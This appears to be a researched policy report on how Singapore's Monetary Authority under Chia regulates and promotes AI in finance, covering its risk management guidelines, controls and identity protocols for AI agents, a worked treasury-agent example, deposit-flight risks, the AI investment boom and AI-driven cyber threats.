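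Some uses of AI were well established. MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes banks using machine learning to spot abnormal market movements, estimate how early borrowers would repay loans and detect money laundering. Wong (2023) said in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Use Of Artificial Intelligence* that AI also helped MAS find possible market manipulation and identify financial advisers who were more likely to mis-sell products.

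Wong's answer on conflicts of interest shows that general rules still applied to AI, even though the AI guidance was voluntary. MAS also had guidelines on technology risk, outsourcing and business continuity. The MindForge paper said that most of these should work for generative AI, but that technology risk management might need the most adaptation. None of them was a supervisory standard written for AI, with common expectations for how a firm should list its AI systems, judge their risks and test them.

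Some of the pressure for such a standard came from financial institutions, which Chia said in 2025 had asked for more regulatory clarity on AI. He defended the earlier restraint in much the same terms as Menon, saying that MAS "did not run ahead of innovation with prescriptive regulation" and had first worked with firms to understand the risks. Almost a year after the handover, MAS was still only considering supervisory guidance on AI for all financial institutions, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*.

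## What has he done and said about AI since taking office?

Under Chia, MAS has moved from voluntary AI principles to supervisory guidelines for every financial institution in Singapore. It issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they begin to take effect a year later. Chia has argued for flexible rules, for helping smaller firms adopt AI, and for limits on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as payments with little human direction.

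### The AI Risk Management Guidelines

Chia announced MAS's proposed AI risk guidelines at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 13 November 2025, and MAS consulted on them until 31 January 2026. They followed a 2024 review of how banks used AI, according to A-Team Insight's *Singapore Regulator Frames AI Risk Reduction Guidelines*. The guidelines describe what MAS expects a firm to have in place, whereas the earlier FEAT principles described the qualities that AI decisions should have.

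The guidelines have four parts, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025): oversight, risk management systems, controls over each AI system's life cycle, and the skills and capacity to use AI. Under the second part, a firm identifies where it uses AI, keeps an inventory of those uses and rates the "risk materiality" of each, meaning how much it matters if something goes wrong. MAS's consultation paper asked firms to consider the possible impact on themselves and their customers, the complexity of the AI, and how heavily they rely on it.

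Suppose a bank has one AI system that summarises internal meetings and another that approves small loans without human review. Staff can correct a bad summary, but a faulty lending model might reject thousands of good customers before anyone noticed. The bank would rate the lending system as more material and control it more strictly. It would check the training data, test the model for accuracy and fairness before launch, and decide when a person must step in. After launch, it would watch for falling accuracy and retest the model after any significant change.

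The proposal would require only basic policies from firms that used AI lightly, but comprehensive measures from firms that had built AI into their business processes, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. Branches and subsidiaries of foreign groups could use their parent's framework.

The clearest change MAS made after the consultation was to replace its proposed single 12-month transition with two stages. It expects firms to meet the requirements on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability by 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS kept the four-part structure, and the guidelines cover all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents.

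The extra year gives firms more time for the most technical work. It also means MAS will not expect full life cycle controls until almost three years after the proposal. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

The final guidelines also hold firms accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank therefore can't blame its supplier when the supplier's model harms a customer, but the guidelines don't give the bank access to the model's training data or design, a lack of access that the MindForge consortium had already identified as a problem.

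### Principles, with a handbook for the details

Chia defended the use of principles over detailed rules, saying that AI is "a fast-moving space". He wanted the guidelines to set a flexible framework and a separate industry handbook to give details that could change with the technology. He also argued that good controls help firms adopt AI, because how quickly a firm can use AI and how much autonomy it can allow depend partly on how strong its controls are.

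Project MindForge published a short Executive Handbook on the day of the proposal. A longer handbook and a set of case studies followed on 20 March 2026. The project had developed them with 24 industry partners, according to MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). The longer handbook's four sections match those of the proposed guidelines (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*). Chia said, for example, that the guidelines would require firms to assess materiality, and the handbook would show how other firms had done so.

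This arrangement lets firms learn from people who run real AI systems. But some of the firms MAS supervises helped write the examples of good practice, and they have an interest in examples that are cheap to follow. The handbook's effect will depend largely on whether MAS's inspectors accept its methods as sufficient or ask for more when a particular system needs it.

In its own summary of the responses, MAS reported "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, though firms can support the approach while disliking some of the requirements. Conventus Law, a legal news site, described the proposal as generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but expected its detailed controls to require major compliance work.

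### Helping firms adopt AI

MAS has also tried to spread the use of AI. Chia described two programmes in November 2025:

- PathFin.ai is a shared library of AI tools and practices that financial firms have already tried. One tool helps corporate treasurers manage cash in several currencies, and another uses agents to process insurance claims from start to finish.
- BuildFin.ai brings financial firms together with technology companies and research institutes to work on problems that they share. Its first project is a speech-to-text model for Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, and the mix of languages that customers speak. Existing models struggle with it. The government research agency A*STAR is developing the model with financial firms, which can pool their data.

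PathFin.ai had 20 participating institutions when it opened in July 2025 and more than 100 by November. These figures don't show how many had used any of the shared tools or how many were small firms.

In June 2026 MAS announced the Future of Finance Institute, meant to speed up the adoption of new financial technology. In July Chia said its "Innovation Garage" would bring together financial and technology firms to develop and test new uses, including agents and fraud detection. The institute would also connect the industry with university researchers. It has since opened, with AI as its first subject, according to MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026).

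Chia gave a further reason for these programmes in a newspaper interview before the November 2026 festival. He said regulators should aim for a level playing field where smaller institutions could also adopt AI, and that he did not want competition to become "a winner-takes-all situation" (Tan, 2026, *AI should not lead to a winner-takes-all scenario*). The institute will expand PathFin.ai to match firms with suitable tools.

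The concern is reasonable, because a small insurer cannot spread the cost of AI engineers, data and testing over millions of customers as a large bank can. Shared tools reduce that disadvantage, but the new guidelines could increase it because some compliance costs are much the same for small and large firms. This is a practical reason for MAS to ask less of firms that use little AI.

To help workers as well as firms, MAS and the Institute of Banking and Finance have published a map of how generative AI will change the main jobs in the financial sector, and are working with employers on training. Twenty-three banks, insurers and asset managers have promised to train more than 80,000 employees in Singapore in AI skills by 2028, according to a report on the 2026 festival by the Thai news site RYT9.

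### Agents and bank passwords

Chia made his most detailed public comments on AI agents in his keynote at that festival on 19 November 2026. Some customers were already giving agents the login details for their financial accounts. "I would not advise giving personal agents such access," he said, explaining that there was too little assurance that it was safe, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

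When an AI agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank may not know that it is dealing with software, whether the customer authorised it, or whether it is following its instructions. Chia asked who would be responsible if an agent made a mistake or exceeded its instructions, according to *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026).

MAS's proposed solution builds on SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), its initiative on controls for AI agents while they act, which it had described in a white paper earlier in the year. Chia drew several lessons from the first phase. An agent needs enough freedom to be useful, but within clear limits. The bank must be able to establish the agent's identity and its authority to act for the customer. The agent's instructions should specify what it may do and under what conditions. The more discretion an agent has,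 and the more damage it could do, the stronger the controls should be.

In the next phase, MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol. The name echoes "know your customer", the checks banks make on their customers. A bank would use the protocol to learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it came from and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide which transactions to allow and give the agent its own secure channel, so the customer would not have to share a password.

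The protocol could make agents easier to identify and control, but a correctly identified agent can still make a bad decision. An agent's reliability may be the hardest thing to establish. A customer can confirm whom an agent represents, but someone has to test how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and again when its developer changes the underlying model.

UOB, a large bank, is also cautious about AI agents. Its chief financial officer, Leong Yung Chee, said that agents were not something to be "let loose" on customers' life savings (Tan, 2026, *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*). Tan also wrote that widespread use of agents for payments depended on how well organisations and regulators had prepared.

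The day before Chia's keynote, Gan made safe transactions by AI agents one of three national AI missions for financial services, alongside preventing financial crime and financing small businesses, according to *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (2026).

### A worked example: the corporate treasurer's agent

MAS will set up a sandbox with the Future of Finance Institute to test AI agents that use digital money. It will cover customer payments and corporate treasury management, which means making sure a company has enough cash in the right place to pay its bills.

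In Chia's treasury example, an agent monitors a company's cash and upcoming payments, decides when and where to move money, and moves it using tokenised deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens). The company sets the agent's mandate, while the bank sets its own controls and decides the terms on which it accepts each instruction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has S$3 million in its main account and S$1 million in a payments account at the same bank. The company must pay a supplier S$1.4 million from the payments account on Friday. Under its mandate, the agent may move money only between these two accounts, may move no more than S$500,000 at a time, and must leave at least S$2 million in the main account.

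1. On Thursday, the agent finds that the payments account is S$400,000 short and asks the bank to transfer that amount.
2. The bank confirms the agent's identity and its authority to act for the company.
3. The bank compares the request with the mandate. The transfer is below S$500,000, goes to a permitted account and leaves S$2.6 million in the main account.
4. The bank applies its own controls, such as asking a person at the company to confirm an unusual request, and then makes the transfer.

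If the agent asked for S$600,000, the bank should refuse. If the bank let the transfer through without checking, the company would have a good argument that the bank should cover any loss. But suppose the agent misread the due date and moved S$400,000 a month early, costing the company interest. The request would be within the mandate, so the bank would have no obvious reason to refuse it. The company would probably bear the loss, unless it could recover the money from the agent's developer.

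A vague mandate would make the dispute harder to resolve. If the company had told the agent only to "keep enough cash for upcoming bills", the two sides could disagree about whether a transfer was allowed at all. Chia therefore wants instructions to state limits and conditions clearly.

These divisions of responsibility are plausible, but MAS has not adopted them as rules. Chia said that actions and outcomes must "come with accountability" and that customers must keep meaningful control of their agents, but in Goh's account he left open who would pay for an error. The AI Risk Management Guidelines do not clearly settle that question either. They make a bank accountable for AI in its own services, including AI from suppliers, but the agent in this example belongs to the customer.

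The example also keeps both accounts at one bank because, as Chia said in 2025, banks had used tokenised deposits effectively within their own systems but still had to show that they could work across several banks and networks. A treasurer with accounts at five banks would gain more from an agent, but those banks would have to agree on how to identify the agent and transfer the tokens.

### Could agents drain a bank's deposits?

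Even agents that follow their instructions perfectly could cause problems if many act at once. In the same keynote, Chia warned that agents could move money quickly in response to small incentives, creating risks for banks' liquidity (having enough cash to meet withdrawals) and for financial stability, RYT9 reported.

Banks lend out much of the money customers deposit and rely on most customers leaving their deposits in place. Someone with S$20,000 in savings would gain only S$40 a year by moving it to a bank that paid 0.2 percentage points more interest, so many people would not bother. An AI agent could compare rates every day and move the money with almost no effort from the customer. Customers would earn more, but a bank could lose a large share of its deposits soon after a rival raised its rate.

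Deposit insurance, which Chia helped to set up in Singapore, would do little to prevent these withdrawals, because customers would be moving money to earn more, not out of fear for their bank. Chia suggested that banks might need to consider limiting transactions by AI agents, and that regulators would need to assess the effect on financial stability. A limit would give a bank time to raise cash, though customers could get round it by moving the money themselves. He presented this as an early warning about a technology that few people yet use to move their deposits.

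### The AI investment boom

On 28 July 2026, presenting MAS's annual report, Chia warned that the world economy and financial markets had become highly dependent on continued investment in AI data centres and chips. He gave these figures:

| Measure | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|
| Growth in Asia's exports, 2026 to date | More than 70%, up from 46% in 2024 |
| Market value of the S&P 500 index of US shares | Around 40% |
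| MSCI EM Asia share index | More than 30% |
| New US investment-grade bonds | Around half |
| New US high-yield bonds | 38% |
| New US venture capital funding | 87% |

Chia thought existing orders and the large technology companies' strong cash flows would support investment in the near term. He considered the medium term less certain, because planned spending had outgrown those companies' cash flows and AI revenue. They would need to borrow or raise large sums, and investors would increasingly want to see sales that justified the risk.

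He described two outcomes. In the first, AI makes businesses across the economy more productive, revenue grows and the boom continues. Incomes and demand would rise, and so could inflation, although higher productivity would push prices down. Central banks would have to reconsider how fast their economies could grow without overheating. In the second, the returns disappoint and companies cut their investment sharply. Demand for chips would fall, shareholders would feel poorer, and lenders could lose money on companies with weak finances. Credit could then become harder to get, even for firms outside AI.

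Chia did not say which outcome was more likely. The outcome matters greatly to Singapore, whose economy grew 6% year on year in the first half of 2026, as a surge in technology-related industries more than offset losses in energy-related ones.

MAS's stress tests included a sharp tightening of financial conditions, one way an AI slump could affect Singapore. Chia reported that the financial system remained broadly resilient, with small pockets of weakness among heavily indebted households and companies. MAS reached a similar view in its September financial stability review. It found that economies benefiting from AI exports and investment were the most vulnerable if the boom cooled, but that Singapore's firms and households had good buffers, according to CNA's *MAS warns of fresh global shocks and AI pullback* (2026).

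### AI-enabled attacks and scams

In the same July address, Chia explained why MAS had issued its April advisory on cyber defences and followed it on 1 July with compulsory AI-assisted testing for key institutions. Advanced AI models can find many more software flaws, including in products that several financial firms share. They have also cut the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack from weeks to days or even hours. Firms therefore have to fix more flaws in less time, and a rushed fix can disrupt a bank's services.

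MAS will share lessons from the tests with the rest of the industry. It intends to require assessments and plans from key institutions, covering how well they can repair flaws at scale, test changes before using them, and restore important systems after a disruption. MAS and senior technology staff from major institutions have formed a taskforce with the Association of Banks in Singapore to share expertise, try out defensive AI tools and write guidance.

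MAS acted much faster here than on firms' own use of AI, for which it is giving them two years to comply fully with the AI Risk Management Guidelines. The difference fits Chia's stated aim of regulating at the right time and in proportion to the risk, since attackers can strike during a transition period.

AI also makes scams more convincing, for example through deepfakes that impersonate someone the victim trusts. Chia said that existing obstacles, such as delays on risky transfers, were still useful, but that banks had to use AI in their own defences. MAS is reviewing how well they do so. It is also working with five banks, the police and the government's technology agency to test whether AI can detect more scams when trained on data from several banks. A single bank sees only part of the trail when a victim's money passes through several accounts in minutes. MAS expects results in 2027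 and will use them to help decide whether to build a shared detection system for the whole industry.
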